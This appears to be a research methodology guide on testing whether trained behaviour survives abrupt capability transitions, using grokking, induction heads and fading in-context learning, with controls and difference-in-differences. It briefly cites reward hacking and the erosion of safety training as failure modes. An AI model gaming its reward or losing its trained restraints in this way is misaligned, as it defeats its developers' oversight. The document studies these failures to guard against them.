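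Training from scratch to 6.3 billion tokens takes only about a fifth more compute than resuming from a public checkpoint, and it lets each seed have its own starting weights. Resumed runs all start from the same weights, so they could agree with one another because of some accident in the original run. Xu found one very strong induction head in Pythia 1B by about 2.1 billion tokens. Stopping there would cut the compute for the resumed run by about four-fifths, but it would leave no time to see whether the planted property recovers.

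For tiny networks, the rule gives figures that are almost meaningless. The network in which ICL fades has roughly 850,000 weights, most of them in the layer that scores its 12,800 possible labels. It sees 20 million sequences of five tokens, so the rule gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or five seconds of work for the same GPU. But Singh and colleagues (2025) used batches of 32 sequences, and

20,000,000 ÷ 32 = 625,000 steps

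Each step needs the weights from the previous one, so the steps cannot run at the same time. Even at 1,000 steps per second, the run would take more than ten minutes and leave most of the processor idle.

| Run | Approximate operations | Steps, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, five-token task | 10¹² | 31,250 |
| Grokking, addition modulo 113 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 40,000 |
| Fading ICL, two layers | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 625,000 |
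| In-context regression, eight layers | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 500,000 |
| Fading ICL, 12 layers | 10¹⁷, plus the processing of pictures | 50,000,000 |
| Pythia 1B, from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2,500 |

The billion-parameter model needs 60,000 times as many operations as the two-layer ICL network but only 1/250 as many steps. The large number of steps is why the original experiments on fading ICL used so much hardware time despite their small networks. Singh and colleagues (2023) ran them on 16 TPU cores, and at 100 steps per second, 50 million steps would take almost six days.

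For tiny networks, efficient code therefore matters more than powerful hardware. The seven-minute laptop run depended on compiling the training code, which removes most of the delay between operations. Singh and colleagues (2024) estimate that the same run would have taken about 330 minutes without compilation. At the compiled speed, training on 20 million sequences would take 2 hours and 20 minutes, though the fading-ICL network would need somewhat longer because it has many more labels to score. Researchers can also train many seeds side by side on one GPU, since each run leaves most of the GPU unused.

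In the regression task, larger batches reduce the number of steps without changing the transition, at least within limits. Raventós and colleagues trained networks for a million steps with batches of 128, 500,000 with batches of 256, and 250,000 with batches of 512. The networks ended up behaving the same way, because each had seen the same number of sequences. Larger batches aren't an option for grokking, because each step already uses the whole training set. In the regression task, using fewer tasks also reduces the number of steps. In a smaller network, the step at which the outputs came closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

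Each run also takes labour, which is harder to put in a table. A researcher has to find the frequencies again for every grokking run and the relevant heads again for every induction run. The five-token task and the two-layer ICL task have a practical advantage here because the same public code covers both and supports clamping during training. Clamped runs sometimes need extra computation at each step, but they took less time overall because the networks learned sooner.

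### Does either change resemble a left turn?

Krakovna and colleagues list several ways a system's capabilities could come to generalize far. In all of them, useful learning or reasoning happens outside the training process, much as human culture advances without any change in our genes. In one, training finds a general meta-learning algorithm, a method for learning new things. This algorithm replaces a collection of domain-specific heuristics, and the system then learns much faster.

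Induction heads are a very small example of such a method, because they let a model pick up a new pattern from its input without changing its weights. Alignment training changes weights, so it has no direct influence on what a model picks up this way.

The circuit's sudden formation also fits an explanation Krakovna and colleagues give for abrupt change. A system might steadily improve at many skills that are all limited by one missing skill, then gain a great deal at once when it acquires that skill. In the product model of induction heads, the matching and copying parts likewise achieve little until the previous-token part is in place.

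The resemblance is limited, though. Copying is one narrow skill, and the HAPAX experiments suggest that few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt transition. In Pythia 1B, the heads form within about the first 2% of training, before the model can hold a conversation or have anything like values. The left turn is supposed to happen to an already capable system that developers believe they have aligned.

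Byrnes's account of the danger makes copying look even less relevant. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he attributes human progress to the combination of generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and continuing to build on them. A system that did all three could go far beyond its training data and would then face options that its alignment training never covered. An induction head selects only in the sense of finding a match, and it retains nothing after the input ends. On this view, no transition in a fixed task comes close to a left turn, because the network never creates new situations for itself.

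Grokking captures a different part of the hypothesis, which is that the general method *replaces* the earlier heuristics in the meta-learning scenario. Similarly, a network that groks addition replaces its memorized answers with a rule. If a planted property depended on the old solution, it could disappear too. Induction heads mostly add to what a language model already does. The model retains what it learned about which words usually go together, so a property that depends on that knowledge may be less likely to be lost.

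But the rule that replaces the memorized answers works only for addition and does not help the network learn anything else. It also takes over when a small training set is repeated thousands of times, and language models are rarely trained that way.

Grokking replaces one solution with another but doesn't give the network a new way to learn, while forming induction heads does give it one but replaces little. The three-task labelling experiment by Minegishi and colleagues comes closer to doing both, because its network moves from stored answers to working out the task from examples. It is an attractive variant when resemblance matters most, although its steps are less distinct in networks with several attention heads.

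Fading ICL and fading ridge regression are transitions in the wrong direction for this purpose. The network replaces a general method with one tied to its training data, which resembles a sharp left turn being reversed.

### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

All of this assumes that an abrupt change is the right thing to imitate. In 2022, researchers reported that large language models could do tasks at which smaller ones failed almost completely. Nanda and colleagues point out that the loss fell smoothly as models grew, even where benchmark scores jumped.

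Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each token | Share of answers fully correct |
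|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

When an answer counts only if every token is correct, the score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though accuracy on each token rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models seemed to improve much more smoothly with size.

This criticism does not apply to induction heads in the same way. The product in the table comes from the scoring rule, but the one in the induction circuit is part of the network, so the loss itself drops suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues were also comparing models of different sizes, not following one model through training. A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, since a system that gets nine steps right in a cyberattack that needs ten has achieved little.

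Progress from one model to the next looks fast but fairly continuous. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has grown roughly exponentially over several years of models.

This trend compares finished models, so it cannot show what happened while each was training. It also averages over many tasks, so it could rise smoothly even if many small abilities each appeared abruptly at different times. So far, the trend is evidence only against one enormous jump in all abilities at once.

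Krakovna and colleagues treat suddenness as an optional part of the hypothesis, and alignment might also fail during a gradual gain in ability. An experiment that uses only abrupt transitions could not show whether alignment failed because of the new ability or because it arrived quickly. The five-token task can separate these causes, because clamping all but one part of the circuit lets a network gain the same ability smoothly. Alignment could also change abruptly while ability does not. Nanda and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that making a model as little as 30% larger could lead to *reward hacking*, where a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

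### Which transition for which question

The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

- **Does a trained behaviour survive when a general rule replaces memorized answers?** Grokking is the best choice. Its final algorithm is known in full, and keeping mirrored pairs on the same side of the split gives a closely matched control.
- **Does it matter how suddenly an ability arrives?** The five-token induction task allows a direct comparison between an abrupt run and a smooth, clamped one.
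- **Does the same thing happen in a language model?** Induction heads in pretraining are the only candidate here that forms abruptly in ordinary text. A 70-million-parameter model is cheap enough for repeated runs, and a billion-parameter model can then check the main result.
- **Can a change of strategy do damage without any gain in ability?** Fading ICL suits this question, with matched exemplars as the control.
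- **How closely does a failure follow the change in strategy?** In-context regression gives an exact distance to each strategy at every checkpoint. If the question is about circuits, Markov chains are better.

A researcher with no strong preference among these questions should probably start with the five-token task. It needs the least compute, it is as well understood as grokking, and the same kind of circuit forms in real language models. If a planted property fails in the laptop experiment, the researcher can look for the same failure, in the same kind of heads, in a model trained on ordinary text, a follow-up that grokking doesn't offer.

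## Running the measurement

Whichever transition a researcher chooses, they locate it in pilot runs, plant a property, decide whether to keep training on that property, and then compare the host run with a control run. Much of the work is ruling out causes other than the transition, because a small network's behaviour can change for several reasons at once.

### Locating the transition

The pilot runs contain no planted property. They show when the transition happens, how long it takes, and how much both vary between seeds.

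Accuracy curves are noisy, and two people may place the same jump at different steps. To avoid this, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy:

accuracy at step t = (c + d)/2 + (d − c)/2 × erf(s(t − T))

Here erf is the error function, a standard curve that rises from −1 to 1. Accuracy starts at c and ends at d, T is the step at which it is halfway up, and s sets how sharp the rise is. The steepest slope is (d − c)s/√π, and the rise takes about 1.8/s steps to go from 10% to 90% complete.

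For example, suppose accuracy on the five-token induction task rises from 0.5 to 1, and the fit gives T = 12,000 and s = 0.002. Most of the rise then takes about 900 steps, and more than 99% of it falls between steps 11,000 and 13,000.

Miller and colleagues fitted the same curve to training accuracy to measure delay separately from sharpness. Their relative gap is the midpoint for unseen examples divided by the midpoint for training examples, minus 1. Grokking has a large gap, while the five-token task has a gap close to zero because both curves rise together. In the two set-ups they tested, neither of them a transformer, the transition was less sharp when the gap was larger. Lengthening the delay to get more time for measurements may therefore make the transition less sharp.

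The fit shows when accuracy changes, but not when the network changes internally. In grokking, the internal change starts much earlier, so the researcher needs a progress measure to choose the "before" checkpoint. Transient in-context learning needs one curve for the rise and another, with a much lower sharpness, for the fall.

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual change look sudden, so the researcher should also plot a continuous measure, such as the loss, induction strength, or the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers. If only the accuracy curve jumps, the transition may not be abrupt enough to serve as a host.

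Several pilot seeds are necessary because timing varies so much. In Ootani's ten runs on addition modulo 10, the jump came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. Timing also varied in language models when Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds per size. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned to do it.

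Baherwani and colleagues found each point by binary search, testing a checkpoint halfway through training, then halfway through the remaining half, and so on. This takes about eight tests per model instead of 154. Binary search works only for an ability that the model keeps once it has it, so it would not suit fading ICL or the planted property, which could fail and then recover.

For tiny networks, the researcher can save a checkpoint at every epoch. Each checkpoint of Ootani's network takes up about 47 kilobytes, so 1,500 epochs need about 71 megabytes. A model with a billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes per checkpoint at the same precision. For a model that size, it makes sense to save densely only around the expected transition, with a margin wide enough to include seeds that transition early or late.

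Before the main runs begin, the researcher should write down how to choose the "before" and "after" checkpoints, so that they aren't tempted to pick the pair with the largest fall.

### Choosing a property the network can already break

The network must be able both to follow the property and to break it before the transition. If it cannot follow the property, there is nothing to lose. If it cannot break the property, its good score is meaningless. These three designs meet the condition:

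| Host transition | Planted property | How the network can break it beforehand | Where to test whether it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Output "stop" when the sum ends in a warning sign | Give the memorized answer | Sums outside the training pairs |
| Induction-head formation | Output "stop" for one character, and never copy its label | Repeat the only label in the context | Sequences with two different labels |
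| Fading ICL | Follow the context over stored labels when a marker appears | Give the stored label | Characters that never appeared with the marker |

For grokking, the warning can be a second kind of equals sign, which keeps the input the same length. The network learns to give the sum after the usual sign and "stop" after the warning sign, using the same training pairs for both. Any number it gives after a warning sign is a violation.

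This rule may be too easy to keep, because the output depends on a single symbol. Memorized wrong answers are at the other extreme, because grokking is known to remove them. *To grok or not to grok* describes networks that learned modular addition from data in which a random share of the answers were wrong. Without weight decay, a network could learn to add correctly and still remember the wrong answers. With strong weight decay, it first learned both, then abruptly began giving the true sum even for pairs it had memorized incorrectly. When 35% of the training answers were wrong, its accuracy on the training data settled near 65%, while its accuracy on unseen sums was close to 100%.

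A few scattered wrong answers would therefore make a good positive control, a property that should break. If the measurement doesn't detect their disappearance, it could also fail to detect damage to the "stop" rule. A rule of intermediate difficulty might require "stop" whenever the first number is on a list of ten.

*To grok or not to grok* also offers a way to find where such exceptions are stored. In a network that has learned to add, many neurons have weights that rise and fall regularly from one number to the next. The *inverse participation ratio* measures this regularity. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the different frequencies in a neuron's weights, then

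ratio = Σ f⁴ / (Σ f²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one frequency contributes, and about 0.01 if 97 contribute equally. In a simple two-layer network without attention, removing the neurons with the lowest ratios erased the wrong answers but left accuracy on unseen sums high. A researcher could remove low-ratio neurons to see whether the "stop" rule depends on them.

For the five-token induction task, the researcher picks one of the 50 characters as forbidden. When that character is the query, the correct output is a sixth label, "stop", instead of the label beside it. The network is trained on this rule only with sequences whose two labels are the same, a kind it can already answer on the plateau. Sequences with two different labels then test whether the rule extends to them. The researcher must exclude the forbidden character as a query from ordinary training sequences, because they would teach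 the network to copy its label.

The rule could fail here even if the association behind it is intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's score for "stop" is 2 units above its score for the copied label. If those are the only serious candidates, "stop" has a probability of 88%. If a new induction head then adds 4 units to the copied label, the probability of "stop" drops to 12%, although the association is as strong as before. Recording the two scores separately would distinguish this from forgetting.

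For fading ICL, the Flip score alone is not enough to measure planted behaviour, because it falls even if nobody planted anything. Before ICL fades, the researcher therefore adds some sequences with swapped labels, each with a marker, and trains the network to follow the context in them. The planted part of the behaviour is then the difference between the Flip scores with and without the marker. If the marked score stays high while the unmarked score falls to zero, the training has preserved context-following on marked sequences that the network would otherwise have lost.

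### Whether to keep training on the property

The researcher next decides whether training on the property should continue through the transition. Each option tests something different:

- **Stop before the transition.** This tests whether the property lasts without support. It is the harshest option, and the hardest to interpret when strong weight decay could erase the property before the transition comes.
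- **Continue on familiar inputs only.** This tests whether the property extends to what the network has just learned to do.
- **Continue on all inputs.** This tests whether training can hold the property in place while the network reorganizes. Success is likely and would show little, but failure would be striking.

Continuing alignment training on familiar inputs most closely matches the sharp left turn that Soares predicted. Developers would presumably still be doing alignment training during that turn, but they could not train on situations their system had never been able to handle.

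A researcher could also keep mixing a few of the old examples into later training, which is called *replay*. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies replay as a way to protect safety training in language models. Running the experiment with 0%, 1% and 5% replay, for example, would show how much replay is needed to maintain the property. Whatever the choice, the host and control runs should get the same planted examples at the same steps.

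### The control run and the estimate

Ideally the researcher plants the property once, saves a checkpoint, and continues both the host run and the control run from that checkpoint. The effect is the property's change in the host run minus its change in the control run over the same steps.

Suppose the property's score falls from 0.96 to 0.71 in the host run and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the control run. These numbers are invented. The effect is

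(0.71 − 0.96) − (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.20

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied it to checkpoints of Pythia models to measure how much better a model predicts a piece of text because it trained on that text. They subtracted the model's improvement on text it never trained on from its improvement over the same steps on a batch of training text.

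The method depends on two assumptions. The first, *parallel trends*, is that without the transition, the property would have changed by the same amount in both runs. Nobody can observe this directly, but the researcher can check whether the two scores move together before the transition. If the host run is already losing one point more than the control every 1,000 steps, 10 points of a 20-point effect over 10,000 steps may have nothing to do with the transition.

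*No anticipation* means that the transition has no effect until after the "before" measurement. In grokking, a checkpoint taken just before accuracy jumps can violate this assumption, because the growing algorithm may already have weakened the property.

The two runs should also start with nearly equal scores, because otherwise even the sign of the effect can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the host run falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and the control run from 0.80 to 0.70. The host run's score fell by less, so the effect is +0.06 in raw scores. But its error rate grew fivefold, while the control's grew by half. On a log-odds scale, which compares successes with failures, the effect is about −1.1. Continuing both runs from one checkpoint avoids the problem, provided that the control's restrictions do not immediately change its output.

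The transition comes at a different step for each seed, so every host run needs its own "before" and "after" steps, and its control should be measured at the same steps. If the control only delays the transition, the "after" measurement has to come before the delayed transition begins.

### How the result can mislead

A network that is too weak to break a rule appears to follow it. The researcher can detect this problem by checking whether a network trained without the rule also scores well before the transition. In the five-token task, for example, the researcher might score the forbidden character by how often the network avoids copying its label. On the plateau, a network trained without the rule splits its answers between the two labels and scores about 50%. After the transition, it copies correctly and scores close to zero, so the score falls by about 50 points even though there was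 never a rule to break. The share of "stop" answers does not have this flaw, because in a network without the rule it is near zero both before and after the transition.

Something similar happens in real language models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". To answer correctly, a model must avoid repeating the name that appears twice. Early in training, Pythia models chose each name about equally often. The 160-million-parameter model then got worse, and by step 2,000 it preferred the right name only 32% of the time. It later recovered to nearly perfect accuracy. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the loss curve did not reveal the temporary drop in accuracy.

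At the low point, some attention heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that suppresses this name in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on it. Suppression had barely begun to form, so the early fall was not caused by its loss. Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in all nine other training runs of this model they examined, which used different seeds or data orders.

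The dip also shows why one "after" measurement is not enough. Measuring only at step 2,000 would show serious damage that is gone by the end of training. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, too far apart to locate the low point precisely. A separate training run with checkpoints every 50 steps placed its own low point at step 2,850. In a planted-property experiment, measurements should continue well past the transition, though in grokking they should stop before the late collapse that Prakash and Martin found.

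Ordinary forgetting of a planted property can look like damage caused by the transition. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reviews earlier studies showing that even harmless further training can weaken a language model's safety training. One of those studies found more damage when safety training came before training on another task than when it came after. Planting a property before inducing a transition follows the more damaging order.

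If forgetting is the cause, the score should also fall in the control run, and the fall should begin before the transition. Differences between seeds provide another check. For each seed, the researcher can fit the S-shaped curve to both the property's decline and the new ability, then compare the midpoints. If the transition comes at epoch 320 in one run and epoch 760 in another, damage from the transition should shift with it, whereas forgetting should come at about the same epoch in both because it depends on the amount of training.

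The planted data can delay or prevent the transition. Singh and colleagues (2024) found that adding labels or characters makes induction heads form later, and the "stop" rule adds a label. In grokking, a network trained on too many wrong answers memorizes all its training data and doesn't generalize. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that both generalization and the change in the network's internal structure deteriorate gradually as the share of wrong answers grows. For fading ICL, the marked sequences reward the network for using the context, so including many of them might prevent ICL from fading.

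The researcher can detect whether the planted examples change the transition by comparing its midpoint and sharpness in the planted runs with those in the pilot runs. A modest delay is harmless if the researcher moves the measurements to match. If the transition disappears or becomes much more gradual, the experiment needs fewer planted examples.

The control may differ from the host run in more than the transition. A gap in performance on tasks unrelated to the new ability is a warning sign. For example, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with HAPAX, the training method that discourages copying. After 5,000 steps, it had a loss of 3.76 on held-out text, compared with 2.67 for the normal model. The smaller amount of training data did not cause this gap, since leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave a loss of 2.70. A planted property might do worse in the HAPAX model only because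 that model is worse at predicting text in general.

Grokking can be compared with controls in which networks gain the same ability without the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes networks in which changing one number, a multiplier on the weights, turns grokking into ordinary learning. The two kinds of training usually gave final accuracies within a few percentage points of each other, but the networks encoded what they had learned differently, which could affect a planted property. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers that combine two facts to reach an answer. Networks that saw many worked combinations learned quickly and ended up reasoning in the same way as networks that grokked, although their training data differed.

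Both runs gain the new ability, so these controls test only whether the delay matters. No single control is perfect, so the most convincing result would come from two controls that differ from the host run in different ways. If both give an effect near −0.20, an accidental difference in one of them is unlikely to explain it.

Results from a single seed can mislead even when the rest of the experiment is sound. Ootani describes three findings that looked clear in early runs but disappeared with more seeds: a task seemed too hard for the network, changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking. Ootani recommends giving both runs the same seed, so that they share their data split, batch order and starting weights, and keeping the hardware and thread count fixed.

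Averages can hide a further problem. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results can fall into two separate groups across seeds, even when the measure is a continuous loss. Here are two invented sets of effects with the same average:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread damage | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
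| Damage in some runs | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

In the top row, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.32 to −0.08. In the bottom row, two of the five networks lost about half of the property, but the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.13, so a researcher looking only at the average might conclude that nothing had happened. The bottom row may show the more worrying pattern for alignment, because a developer trains a large model once and cannot know which group it will fall into. The researcher should report every seed, including those in which the transition never occurred.

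### Results for and against the hypothesis

Different patterns of results bear differently on the claim that alignment fails when ability suddenly grows:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The property holds on familiar inputs but fails on newly solvable ones, and only in the host run | The closest match to the hypothesis |
| It fails on both kinds of input, and only in the host run | An abrupt reorganization can damage trained behaviour, even where training had covered it |
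| It falls equally in the host and control runs | Ordinary forgetting, which is no evidence either way |
| It fails in an abrupt run but not in a clamped run that gains the same ability smoothly | The suddenness matters, not just the ability |
| It fails and then recovers without help | The new ability arrived before the restraint could catch up |
| It holds on both kinds of input, while the positive control breaks | Evidence against the hypothesis, for this property and this transition |

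A result in favour should also pass the checks for timing and for a second control. The timing of the fall should follow the timing of the transition across seeds, and a network without the planted rule should have been able to break that rule before the transition. The evidence would be stronger if the property failed while training on familiar inputs continued, because a failure after that training stopped might mean only that the property needs that training to persist.

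A statistically insignificant effect is not enough to count as a result against the hypothesis, because a small experiment can easily miss real damage. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 5 percentage points, and run enough seeds to rule out a loss that large. If effects vary between seeds as much as in the top row of the invented example, and average close to zero, this would take about 17 pairs of runs. That is practical for the five-token task, where each run takes minutes, but much less so for a billion-parameter model.

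The survival of one rule would be weak evidence that others would survive, and a rule tied to a single symbol is probably among the easiest to keep. The evidence against fragility would be considerably stronger if harder rules also survived, especially if only the scattered exceptions were lost. If the rules instead failed in order of difficulty, the experiment would show which kinds of trained behaviour are fragile, and a researcher could look for the same order in a language model.
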